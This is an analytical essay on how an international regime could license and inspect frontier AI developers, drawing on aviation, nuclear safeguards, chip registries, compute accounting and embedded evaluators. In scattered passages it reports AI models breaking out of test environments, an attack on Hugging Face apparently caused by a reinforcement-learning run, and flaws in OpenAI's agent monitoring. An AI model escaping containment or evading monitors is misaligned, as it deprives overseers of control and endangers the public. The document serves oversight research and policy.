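Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear weapons because AI, like air travel, is already part of daily life and its rules have to leave room for growth. Governments can also set up an international body quickly when they want one. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month.

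The comparison with aviation fails because the great powers' interests conflict more over AI. None of them gains when another country's airliner crashes, and an inspector who checks an airline's maintenance records learns little of military value. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests in AI, and that some might use an international monitor to learn about their rivals' best companies. They suggest that the organization could be set up outside the UN as an independent nonprofit or a public-private partnership, with board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in AI at the time. A nonprofit might be quicker to set up, but it would still need governments to impose its trade penalties.

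### Chips as a condition

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge puts more weight on hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* pairs an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Unlike the International AI Organization, it would look at individual companies and data centers, and it might eventually send its own inspectors. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree.

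Under the chips agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless the agency had found that it met the standards. The agreement takes its structure from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which restricts exports of nuclear material in a similar way. Governments would build it up gradually:

1. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
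2. Suppliers would record who was responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors would make random checks.
3. Manufacturers would build in security features. A chip might prove its location by how quickly it answered a signal, or slow down or stop without regular approval from outside.
4. Members would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the agency.

Only a few countries would need to take part at first, because the supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rules would affect very little trade, since Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips. A country could not escape the rules by stockpiling chips, because new generations would soon make them uncompetitive. Supplier countries would have their own reason to enforce the agreement, because a "compute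 haven" with weak rules could undercut their companies as a tax haven undercuts their tax systems.

In the example, the UAE would need the agency's approval before it could import enough chips for the data center, and Brazil would not have to do anything. Requiring approval has an advantage over an import ban because it applies pressure before the British company has trained anything.

Once the chips were installed, the agreement would have less effect. If the company trained a dangerous model and the UAE let it, the suppliers could stop new deliveries, but the installed chips would keep working and the company could keep selling the model in Brazil. Chips that needed regular approval from outside the country to keep working would allow a much faster response. They would also let a foreign authority switch off another country's data centers, which many governments would see as a threat in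 itself.

The agreement also does little to constrain the countries that control the chip supply. If the American regulator stopped enforcing the rules, the other supplier countries would have to withhold essential parts and equipment from the United States, where most frontier developers are based. They could do this, since the United States depends on Taiwanese manufacturing and Dutch machines, but it is hard to imagine them doing it to their main ally.

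China would probably be outside the agreement. Belfield gives three reasons: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still offer China more than a complete ban on advanced chips, because it would include a way to get the ban lifted. That argument is weaker now that the United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, because China has little reason to accept foreign monitoring in exchange for access it can already get through bilateral deals. Large gains from better algorithms would weaken the agreement further, and Belfield accepts that his proposals depend on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of compute.

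Countries without a chip industry can still put pressure on developers by setting conditions for access to their customers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Brazil would then have real influence over the British company. But these conditions would give governments no direct control over models that a developer never sells, such as the research models mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

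Certifying national regulators looks like the best basis for an international regime, with restrictions on chips and market access as penalties. Governments would give up less control than under a single agency, since their own officials would still license their own companies. China could also join without opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors, although it would be unlikely to join a system that already denied it chips. The penalties would work best against countries like the UAE, which import their chips and want to attract foreign developers, and worst against the United States and China, where most of the developers are.

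### What the company leaders want

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published plans for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three want independent tests before release and a single body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to models it considers too dangerous. They also want the United States to lead.

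Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for an agency similar to the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a model's release. Outside experts would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Internationally, he wants a coalition of democracies that would use compatible standards, share chips with one another, and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would not issue licenses.

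He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but his plan begins with tighter controls on chip exports to China. In the example, Britain would be a natural founding member, while the UAE might have to accept the coalition's standards to get chips.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), an industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States, which would amount to a license for that market.

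Hassabis would apply the rules to every frontier model, including open-weight and Chinese ones, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The British company could also avoid the body if it sold only in Brazil, although few frontier developers would want to give up American customers.

In a Financial Times article, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum led by the United States. A forum could help regulators agree on tests, but unless its members gave it powers of its own, Britain, the UAE and Brazil would still make the decisions about the British company.

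The companies' later statements differ more on who could stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google would let developers certify themselves to a new industry-funded body, and presents this as an alternative to giving the government power to block models. OpenAI wants to build up the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main testing body, but has not said whether the center should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

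Anthropic now supports a global standards body that could slow or pause releases. It also sees room for a treaty with China, similar to the Cold War limits on nuclear missiles, to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Such a treaty would not necessarily bring China into a licensing system.

None of these plans had become law by December. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still lists a body like Finra among the ideas under discussion, and describes a federal government that relies on export controls and informal negotiation instead. Even if Congress adopted the Hassabis plan in full, a Chinese developer that trained its models at home and sold them only in Brazil would not need the new body's approval.

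## What the nuclear model does and does not provide

National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain, license nuclear reactors and the companies that run them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not, and it has no power to decide who may build what, although people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have in mind an agency with that power.

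Two of the International Atomic Energy Agency's jobs are relevant to the comparison with AI. It uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It also publishes safety standards for preventing accidents. These are binding on the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but elsewhere only if a government makes them so. A country can do well on safeguards and badly on safety. Japan, for example, had an excellent safeguards record when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

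*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of the public argument compares AI with nuclear weapons, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, lists nuclear safety among the parts of the comparison that writers have neglected. This neglect matters for a licensing regime because nuclear licenses are part of safety regulation.

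### How safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires all but five of its members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Suppose a country under these safeguards has a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium.

The government first sends the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of the plant. It must also run a national system to account for the material, and the IAEA trains the officials who do this. Inspectors then visit to check the building against the design.

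From then on the plant keeps books. The operator records all the plutonium that arrives and leaves, and from time to time measures what is in stock. Inspectors want to know how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant began the year with 500 kg, received 300 kg, shipped 400 kg and had 392 kg at the end, 8 kg would be unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error, so inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. The two are harder to tell apart at larger plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg.

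The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. Its goals for how soon it should notice that a significant quantity is missing depend on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
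| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA can miss its goals. In July 2025, it reminded Iran of the one-month goal, when inspectors still had no access to the sites attacked in June (IAEA, 2025).

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record the places where plutonium could leave, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything each time. Routine inspections follow a schedule based on the detection goals, and inspectors sometimes come at short notice.

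All of this concerns material the government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a research center they had been visiting for years. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to accept. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take swabs elsewhere to look for traces of undeclared work.

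Every year the agency draws a conclusion about each country. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reproduces the agency's figures for 2024, when 182 countries had comprehensive agreements and 137 of them had also accepted the Additional Protocol. The agency could conclude for only 75 countries that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

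The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached conclusions about 189 countries in 2023 and 175 in 2024. The number fell partly because some countries with little nuclear material still have an old type of agreement that exempts them from most checks. The IAEA began asking them to update it in 2005, and now says it can no longer draw conclusions about those that have not.

If IAEA inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors, which can refer the offending country to the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency cannot punish anyone itself, so enforcement depends on the Council and the major powers.

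The IAEA's inspection operation is small. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023 and visited more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about eleven days per site. The agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and safeguards take more than a third of it. The whole regular budget is about half the $1 billion in annual research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would count a single company as a frontier AI developer. An AI inspectorate of similar size would be affordable, although it would have to compete with the developers for staff.

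### Who licenses a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor in Britain needs a site license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The license has 36 standard conditions. One requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. The regulator can also require its consent before certain stages, such as loading the first fuel, so the company gets permission in steps under the same license.

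The American regulator keeps at least two inspectors permanently at each plant and can order it to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty in force since 1996, requires its members to have these national licensing systems for civil nuclear power plants and to prohibit anyone from operating a plant without a license. Every three years each government reports on how it meets its obligations, the other governments send written questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers. A poor report brings no penalty. The IAEA also sends teams of experts to review a national regulator or a plant, but only when the government invites them.

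The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the nearest existing precedent for an international rule that frontier AI developers must have a license. It is much weaker than the plan by Trager and colleagues, in which a country with a failing regulator would lose its certificate and its trade. Governments have also resisted strengthening it. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to set stricter requirements for reactor design. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

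Nuclear companies also inspect one another's plants. This began after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Nine months after the accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant.

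About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other companies visits a plant and gives it a grade. The grades are not public, but the heads of the other companies see them and the industry's insurer takes them into account. In the Peach Bottom case, INPO told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar reviews around the world.

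American plants became much more reliable in the decades after 1979, but government regulation also became stricter over that period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. WANO's failure at Fukushima is clearer. The plant's owner was a member, but WANO's reviews had concentrated on daily operation, and WANO added plant design and severe accidents only after the meltdowns.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

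Most parts of the nuclear system have some counterpart in AI, though some fit much better than others.

| Nuclear system | Possible AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of nuclear material | Registry of advanced chips and large data centers | Good, since both are physical |
| Material balance | Record of the compute used for each training run | Partial, since used compute leaves no stock to measure |
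| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Poor, since better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed |
| Detection goal | Time a data center needs for a large training run | Good for single sites |
| Additional Protocol | Right to visit undeclared data centers | Plausible but untried |
| Reactor license with required consents | Developer license with a power to halt training | Good within one country |
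| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Review of each country's AI regulator by other countries | Good, but without penalties |
| INPO and WANO | Developers inspecting one another | Doubtful between close competitors |

The case for licensing several developers rests on the assumptions that states can define dangerous development and that outsiders can see whether developers comply. Nuclear safeguards support these assumptions for the inputs to AI but hardly at all for the models. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is 8 kg short, but it would not reveal that a thief had copied a model's parameters, because the original file would still be there. The Peace Research Center Prague accordingly describes computing power as more tangible than AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms.

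In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear weapons and AI are more different than alike, but that both need finite physical inputs. Belfield goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and argues that AI's inputs are in one respect easier to control, because fewer companies supply them. Worldwide, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. The largest training run possible by 2030 would also be very hard to hide, because he estimates that it would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

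The nuclear method of setting detection goals also works quite well for large data centers. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 of these chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. One with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. To catch a forbidden run before it ended, inspectors would have to check the larger site at least once a month but could leave the smaller one for years. These intervals assume that nobody links a hundred of the smaller sites together, and newer chips would shorten both.

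The threshold is a bigger problem. The IAEA has treated 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity" since the 1970s. Some critics think a skilled designer could build a bomb with less, but the figure is still the right order of magnitude. A compute threshold would go out of date much faster as algorithms improve. An AI agency would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would give it more sites to inspect.

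AI training also leaves less physical evidence than uranium enrichment. Inspectors can sometimes find particles of enriched uranium years after the uranium has been removed, but a chip used in an illegal training run may show no sign of it a month later. Electricity bills would show that a data center had been busy, but not what it was doing. AI inspectors would therefore need reliable records made during the run, which nuclear inspectors can partly do without.

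### What reactor licensing offers

Reactors are a better model than weapons for deciding what a license should require. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder objects that private companies may build a technology that the head of one of them calls comparable in danger to nuclear weapons, which they may not own. But private companies own and run many of America's reactors, and the United States licenses one company, BWX Technologies, to handle highly enriched uranium for navy reactors. Private ownership is compatible with very strict control if the government can inspect the company and stop its work.

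Belfield proposes applying the safety case used in nuclear regulation to AI. Before a large training run, the developer would submit evidence about the abilities and risks it expected, its security and its testing plans. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run. This resembles the British system, in which a licensed operator still needs consent for the next dangerous step.

A safety case depends on evidence, however, and AI developers have much less of it than nuclear operators do. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core heats up when cooling fails, but nobody can calculate in the same way what a model will be able to do after training. METR could not reliably measure what one OpenAI model could do even after it had been built. An AI regulator could still insist on good security and isolated tests, for which the evidence is better, but it would have to be much more cautious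 about a developer's claim that a future model will not be dangerous.

The case for licensing also assumes that rivals can agree on a standard and keep it current. The nuclear record is mixed, since operators learned from one another faster than governments could change the treaty. But INPO had unusually good conditions. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so a company lost few customers by helping a neighbor. The companies also shared a strong interest in preventing accidents, because another one anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every plant.

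Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer from a rival company might pick up commercially useful information during a safety visit. But developers can learn from each other's failures. According to Daalder, Anthropic found that its models had broken out of a test environment only because it checked its logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. INPO's original purpose was to make such checks routine. Developers could start by sharing incident reports, which reveal less than inspections, and use neutral experts when a visit is necessary.

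Nuclear power offers only limited evidence about the benefits of having several AI developers. Many companies run reactors safely under common rules, which shows that separate companies can work to shared standards. But they do not beat their competitors by being the first to switch on a more powerful reactor, so their example does not show whether companies would keep to shared standards in a race.

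### The countries that safeguards exempt

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them and do not have to accept safeguards. All five have made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but each decides which facilities the agency may inspect and can exclude anything connected with national security. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

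Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear model's division between weapon states and other states, inspectors would have full access to a data center in Brazil, but the US and Chinese governments would decide how much access they had to the places where companies train frontier models. Such a treaty might keep other countries out of frontier AI, but it would direct inspections away from most of the developers that a licensing system needs to cover.

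A treaty can treat its members more equally than the nuclear model does. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons for everyone, and its inspectors can visit any member state. Wasil notes that they can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice. But enforcement has depended on power. Syria lost some of its privileges in the convention's organization in 2021, and Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the organization's governing body and faced American sanctions, but the organization did not open an official investigation. A licensing regime needs to ensure that even a state-backed developer loses more than it gains from a breach, and equal rules on paper would not be enough to do that.

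All five nuclear-weapon states belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and let other governments question them about their civil reactors. That is encouraging for an agreement on AI safety, but they give up little by doing so, since they can discuss a power station's cooling pumps without discussing their warheads. Civil and military uses of AI are much harder to separate. The model that answers customers' questions may also be able to find weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and a review of one use could reveal a good deal about the other.

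Trager and colleagues propose reviewing national regulators, which would avoid much of this difficulty. American and Chinese officials would learn little from these reviews about whether any particular developer was obeying the rules, but both governments already accept this form of oversight for reactors.

### The dispute over the analogy

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, is skeptical of global control over AI. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He considers it almost impossible to cover everything happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, let alone claim to govern it all together. He prefers a practical approach with some common criteria, and wants to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as his agency works with Rosatom, the Russian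 state nuclear company.

Grossi's objection is strongest against an agency for all of AI. Regulating only the five to ten companies that Belfield expects to be at the frontier would be a much smaller task, and his common criteria with minimum guarantees are close to the conditions of a license. But Grossi, who heads the agency that others want to copy, notably did not ask for the power to stop an AI company that fails to provide those guarantees.

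Other critics think the analogy misleads people about the technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the analogy was distorting the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the comparison puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on prosperity and encourages false hopes that governments can stop models from spreading. This is a good argument against restricting every capable model, but a weaker one against licensing training runs that only a few companies can afford.

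A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* questions whether the nuclear system worked as well as its admirers think. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. According to a summary by Digi24, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the essay credits much of the lower number to causes other than the system. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and built it anyway. According to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, the essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, citing a Soviet submarine that nearly fired a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

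Inspections help because American pressure on an ally works better when someone can check that the ally has really stopped. But this history is strong evidence against the idea that an AI agency could succeed without the great powers' support. In the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, the United States could offer protection and access to its market, and threaten to withdraw military support. No country has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

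Belfield, who now works at Google DeepMind, anticipated some of these objections. In response to the claim that software is too hard to control, he argues that frontier training depends on scarce chips and huge, visible buildings. This argument holds as long as frontier training needs both, but it does not help once someone has trained and copied a model.

Others object that nuclear rules took too long to develop. President Eisenhower proposed his "Atoms for Peace" plan in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, the NPT took effect in 1970, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Belfield agrees that a similar system for AI might take decades, but expects it to grow by small steps, each of which creates pressure for the next. In September 2024, he wrote that the first steps had already been taken. One of them, the American executive order of October 2023, has since been revoked, which shows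 that governments can also reverse such steps.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has not had its Hiroshima. It argues that recent incidents, in which models escaped their test environments, are unlikely to create enough lasting political pressure for a system of oversight, because they did no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. This may be true of a treaty between great powers, but reactor operators needed much less to start inspecting one another. They founded INPO in the same year as the Three Mile Island accident, even though investigators found that the accident had no detectable effect on public health.

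The White House accord came even sooner, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but none of the six companies that signed it has agreed to let another company's engineers inspect its work.

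## Inspection rights and what they could verify

Frontier developers do not inspect one another, but two have begun to admit outsiders. Six people from METR, an independent evaluator, have worked inside Anthropic using company laptops since October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups a month later. Each company chose the outsiders and agreed with them on what they would see, and no law requires either company to keep admitting them.

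An inspection right would be a legal power to examine a developer's work without the developer's consent. A treaty or statute would have to settle which places inspectors may enter, which data they may see or copy, which people they may question, and how much notice they must give. For example, a license might let inspectors enter any data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips on 24 hours' notice, copy its job logs, and interview its engineers without a manager in the room. A gap in one of these powers can make the others nearly useless. Inspectors who can enter a building at any hour learn little if they can't see the logs, and they may be unable to explain a strange log entry if they can't question the engineer who made it.

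Inspectors would want to know how much compute a developer used, what it used the compute for, and whether the resulting model meets the safety standard. At a known site with good records, they could determine the amount of compute fairly well. Finding out what it was used for is harder and depends heavily on the developer's cooperation. Testing cannot yet establish that a frontier model is safe, although inspectors can check many of the precautions around it.

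| Method | What it could show | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and data-center declarations | How much compute a developer could have used | Proposed |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a site is busy, and perhaps with what kind of work | Ordinary meters exist, but no AI agreement uses them |
| Repeating samples of a training run | Whether the developer's account of the run is true | Tested on small models |
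| Tamper-evident chips | Which programs ran on which chips | Some parts on sale, no complete system |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Problems missing from the records | Legal protection in some places |
| Evaluators inside companies | Whether a developer's safety claims hold up | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement |

### Counting the compute

Suppose a licensee has a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and tells inspectors that it spent 90 days training one model there. The inspectors can estimate how much compute the site could have supplied:

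100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% utilization × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a developer gets in practice. Based on Nvidia's specification, the main data-center version of the H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵, with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but it depends on a shortcut that large training runs seldom use.) Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024.

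If the developer's records account for only nine-tenths of the total, the missing tenth would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train an undeclared model. That is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's.

The gap might also have an innocent cause. Meta's run stopped unexpectedly or for maintenance 466 times in 54 days, and Meta was satisfied with keeping the chips at useful work more than 90% of the time. Inspectors can also misjudge utilization. If they assume 40% and the true figure is 44%, they are off by about a tenth even if nobody has hidden anything. To notice a missing 10²⁵ FLOP at this site, they would have to account for its compute to within about 3%. At a site ten times larger, they would have to get within 0.3%. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with large plutonium plants.

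Inspectors could narrow the gap by counting chip-hours. The site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the software that assigns work in a large data center normally logs which job had which chips. For each block of the unexplained 21.6 million, inspectors could then ask which machines were down, who repaired them and what else was running. Unlike an estimate of operations, a count of chip-hours doesn't depend on the number format used in training. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, and DeepSeek used 8-bit for much of the training of its V3 model, so inspectors who wrongly assumed 16-bit could underestimate the operations by up to half.

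If the threshold were as low as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, this data center could reach it in just under three days, so even weekly visits could come too late to stop a forbidden run. Inspectors would need continuous records from every large site.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot use a data center's records, however good, if they do not know the data center exists. A registry of advanced chips would reduce that risk, and it could start with very few governments. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so the two could register the chips that provide about nine-tenths of it.

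Smuggling would make the registry less complete. Gomes also describes a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each cost about $30,000, that is more than 5,000 chips. Five thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, again above the EU's threshold. The chips may well have gone to many separate buyers, but one such network could supply enough unregistered chips for a whole training run.

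Electricity use reveals large sites but not small ones. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and cooling. Researchers already estimate the size of the biggest AI data centers from satellite pictures and building permits. A site with 5,000 chips would use less than 10 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data center.

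Power and network meters could also give some idea of what the chips are doing. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so their power use rises and falls in step, and they exchange huge amounts of data over fast links. Chips that answer customers' questions work more independently. An inspector could measure these patterns without reading any of the data. But the contrast is weaker than it used to be, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Meters would therefore work least well for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that caused the Hugging Face incident.

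*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a more direct check, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip does not send the right response in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The paper also proposes anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and, later, visits to check that the reports match the hardware and that nobody has tampered with the chips. All of these measures are still proposals.

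### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. Developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a developer also keeps the data and settings, inspectors can pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the later one.

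Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the 90-day run has 10,000 intervals. If a tenth of them are false, 44 random checks would have about a 1% chance (0.9⁴⁴) of missing them all. Repeating 44 intervals would occupy the same data center for less than ten hours. If only one interval in a hundred is false, inspectors would need 459 checks for the same confidence, which would take about four days.

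Inspectors who repeat part of a training run have to accept a near match, because the same calculation on a large cluster seldom gives exactly the same numbers twice. Small rounding errors add up differently each time. The looser the match they accept, the less the check proves. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested related methods on small language models in 2023 and could detect every form of cheating known from earlier research. But frontier runs are vastly larger, and no developer is known to have let an outsider repeat part of one.

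Repeating a run also gives inspectors no information about compute that the developer left out of its records. In the example, inspectors could confirm that nine-tenths of the compute produced the declared model and still not know how the rest was used.

Tamper-evident hardware is meant to close this gap by recording a chip's activity so that its owner cannot change the record without detection. Gomes favors attestation, in which secure hardware produces a signed statement of what a chip has run. With such a system, the hardware would have recorded the missing 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors would not have to rely on the developer's records.

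Some of the necessary technology exists. The H100 has a "confidential computing" mode that can produce signed statements about its own state (attestation), and by December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. But Nvidia designed the confidential mode mainly to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the data center. An inspector needs the chip to resist tampering by its owner, who has it in a private building for years and may have access to a government's laboratories. Nobody has shown that a commercial AI chip can withstand tampering under those conditions. Gomes also lists problems that would remain even if the hardware worked, including the many older chips without these features, the difficulty of running attestation at scale, and the effect on civil liberties.

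### Judging the model

None of these methods would help much in deciding whether a model meets a safety standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings.

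Inspectors can assess a developer's procedures and arguments more reliably than they can determine whether its model is safe. For example, they can establish whether a test environment has internet access or whether staff reported an alert. Scholefield and colleagues propose combining audits of models with audits of information security and of how the company is run.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR decided that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and framing. METR showed that Anthropic's stated reasons for confidence were not good enough, not that the model was dangerous. Such a finding may be the most that an inspector can establish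 at present, and it would be sufficient reason for a licensing body to ask for more evidence.

### Evaluators inside companies

Current programs for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer, grew out of two trials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

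In the other trial, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

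In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations that followed said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

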